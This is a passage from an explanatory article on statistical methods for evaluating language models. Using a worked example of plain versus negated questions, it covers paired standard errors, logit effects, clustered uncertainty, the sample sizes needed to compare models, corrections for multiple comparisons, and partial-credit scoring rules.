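| Plain form wrong | 24 | 56 | 80 |
| Total | 284 | 116 | 400 |

The model scores 80% on the plain forms and 71% on the negated ones, so negation lowers its score by 9 points. Of the 400 facts, it gets 60 right only in the plain form and 24 right only in the negated form, which gives the same difference, (60 − 24) / 400 = 9%. The other 316 facts don't affect the difference because the model gets both forms right or both wrong.

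With *b* = 60, *c* = 24 and *n* = 400, the standard error is

√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² / *n*) / *n* = √(84 − 3.24) / 400 ≈ 2.2 points.

The 95% interval is therefore about 4.6 to 13.4 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole effect. If the evaluator had used 400 facts for the plain items and a different 400 for the negated ones, the standard error would be about 3.0 points. Reducing it to the 2.2 points obtained by using the same facts for both would take roughly 720 facts in each group, and differences in content could still explain the result.

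The same counts give the effect on the logit scale. Let *p* be the chance of answering the plain form of a fact and *q* the chance of answering the negated form. If the two answers are independent for a given fact, the ratio of "right only in the plain form" to "right only in the negated form" is

*p*(1 − *q*) / (*q*(1 − *p*)) = *e*^*f*,

where *f* is the shared format effect plus this model's own. The item's difficulty cancels out. Here the ratio is 60/24 = 2.5, so *f* is ln 2.5, or about 0.92. For a fact with an 80% chance in the plain form, that implies a fall to about 62%. The average fall is only 9 points because the model has a near-certain success or failure on many facts, which leaves their scores little room to move.

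Some of the 84 changes may be unrelated to negation, because models can answer the same question differently from one attempt to the next. The evaluator can check this by asking the plain form twice. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes such a null test, comparing two samples from the same model. If repetition alone produces 20 changes in each direction, many of the changes in the table are noise, but the 36-fact imbalance still needs an explanation. Repeating every form and averaging the results reduces the noise.

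However, extra attempts and rotations don't add new facts. Four rotations of 400 facts produce 1,600 answers per format, but an evaluator who treats them as 1,600 independent items will underestimate the standard error. The remedy in *A Calibrated Instrument* is to resample whole questions, with all their variants, when estimating uncertainty. The paper also cites a 2026 study by Messing, which found that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40–60% too small. If the example's standard error of 2.2 points were half the true figure, the interval would stretch from roughly zero to 18 points.

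The evaluator also has to decide whether the 9 points are a claim about these 400 facts alone or about similar facts in general. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the American standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on all similar questions. The standard error of 2.2 points is for the general claim, whereas a claim about the 400 facts alone needs to allow only for variation between attempts.

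Keller and colleagues recommend generalised linear mixed models, which extend the equation above to many models and items at once. They tested the method on 22 leading models and three benchmarks. The method can also separate variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, gives the example of two tasks on which a group of models averaged about 83%. The models were more consistent across attempts at a question about simple tables than at one about logical validity, so an evaluator would gain more from repeating the logic questions. The UK's AI Security Institute has built HiBayES, a framework for similar analyses of data with several levels, such as attempts within questions and questions within subjects.

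### Why comparing two models takes more items

Suppose a second model gets 50 facts right only in the plain form and 34 only in the negated form. Its format effect is 4 points, with a standard error of 2.3. Negation seems to lower the first model's score by 5 points more than the second's. If the errors in the two estimates are independent, the standard error of this difference is √(2.2² + 2.3²), or about 3.2 points. The 95% interval runs from about −1 to 11, so the two models could handle negation equally well.

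The evaluator needs about 650 facts to have an 80% chance of detecting a single format effect of 5 points. Detecting a 5-point difference between two models' effects takes about 1,300 facts, because both estimates add uncertainty. The difference between two effects is usually smaller than the effects themselves, and halving it to 2.5 points quadruples the number of facts needed to more than 5,000.

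The models' errors are seldom fully independent. If the negated form of a fact is unusually hard, both models may get it wrong, and subtracting one model's loss from the other's on each fact cancels out that shared difficulty. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends analysing such differences question by question instead of comparing overall averages, and calculating beforehand whether a test is large enough to answer the evaluator's question.

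A study of many models and formats also needs to correct for the number of comparisons. Ten models and five formats give 50 format effects, and two or three of them would look significant at the usual 5% level even if no format mattered. Ordinary rankings have the same problem. *evalci* (2026), a software library for these calculations, includes a reanalysis of a public comparison of models, in which a third of the gaps between neighbours in the ranking weren't significant after this correction.

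### Exact match or partial credit?

For multiple-response items, part of the measured format effect depends on the marking rule. Suppose an item asks for every mammal among a bat, an owl, a whale and a shark. The table shows the marks for four possible answers under four rules. The last rule takes the share of right options that the model selected and subtracts the share of wrong options that it selected.

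| Options selected | Exact match | Options judged correctly | F1 | Right share minus wrong share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bat and whale | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bat only | 0 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| All four | 0 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0 |
| None | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Exact match gives zero both to a model that missed one mammal and to a model that selected everything. F1 gives both models the same nonzero score. Counting correct judgements gives them different scores, but it also gives half a point to a model that selects nothing. The last rule gives zero to models that select everything or nothing, and a model that tosses a coin for each option would also average zero.

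Exact match is still the right rule when an incomplete answer is useless or dangerous, as with a list of drugs that a patient must avoid. Partial credit is better for estimating how much a model knows. Reporting both lets readers see whether a low exact-match score comes from broad gaps in knowledge or from one missed option per item. To measure the effect of grouping the statements, the evaluator still needs to test each one separately.

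### Reporting scores by format

A model's total score depends on the test's mix of formats. The model in the worked example would score 79.1% if a tenth of the items were negated and 75.5% if half were. A useful report therefore gives, for each format, the number of items, the chance score, the raw and corrected scores, and the difference from the matched plain items with its margin of error. If the report also gives a total, the evaluator should choose the weight of each format in advance, based on the test's purpose. Readers of the Moral Scenarios results could have seen earlier from such a breakdown that some models did much better when given one story at a time.

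The evaluator can also report how many facts a model gets right in every form. In the worked example, the model got 65% of the facts right in both forms and 86% in at least one. The 65% is a strict measure of reliable knowledge, while the 86% is a generous estimate of what the model knows, because two forms give it two chances to guess.

Humanity's First Exam uses a similar comparison. Kelly and colleagues grouped its prompts into families of four closely related variants and tested 18 models. The best five answered 96–98% of the prompts correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% (range 80.5–92.4%) when they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and variants. Each of the five still solved every family at least once in four tries.

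Much of that drop comes from requiring four correct answers in a row. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, would manage this only 89% of the time. The prompts are also unusually likely to cause errors, since Kelly and colleagues kept only starting prompts that at least one of five models had failed in four attempts. The results are good evidence that leading models still make occasional mistakes on easy questions, but they don't measure how often this happens in ordinary use.

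They also do not isolate the effect of a format. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front "do not have steam rising from them". Several models got it wrong. They might have mishandled the "not", miscounted the mugs or failed to see the steam. Errors in visual perception account for 73% of all wrong answers on the benchmark. Asking how many of the same mugs do have steam rising from them would help tell these explanations apart.
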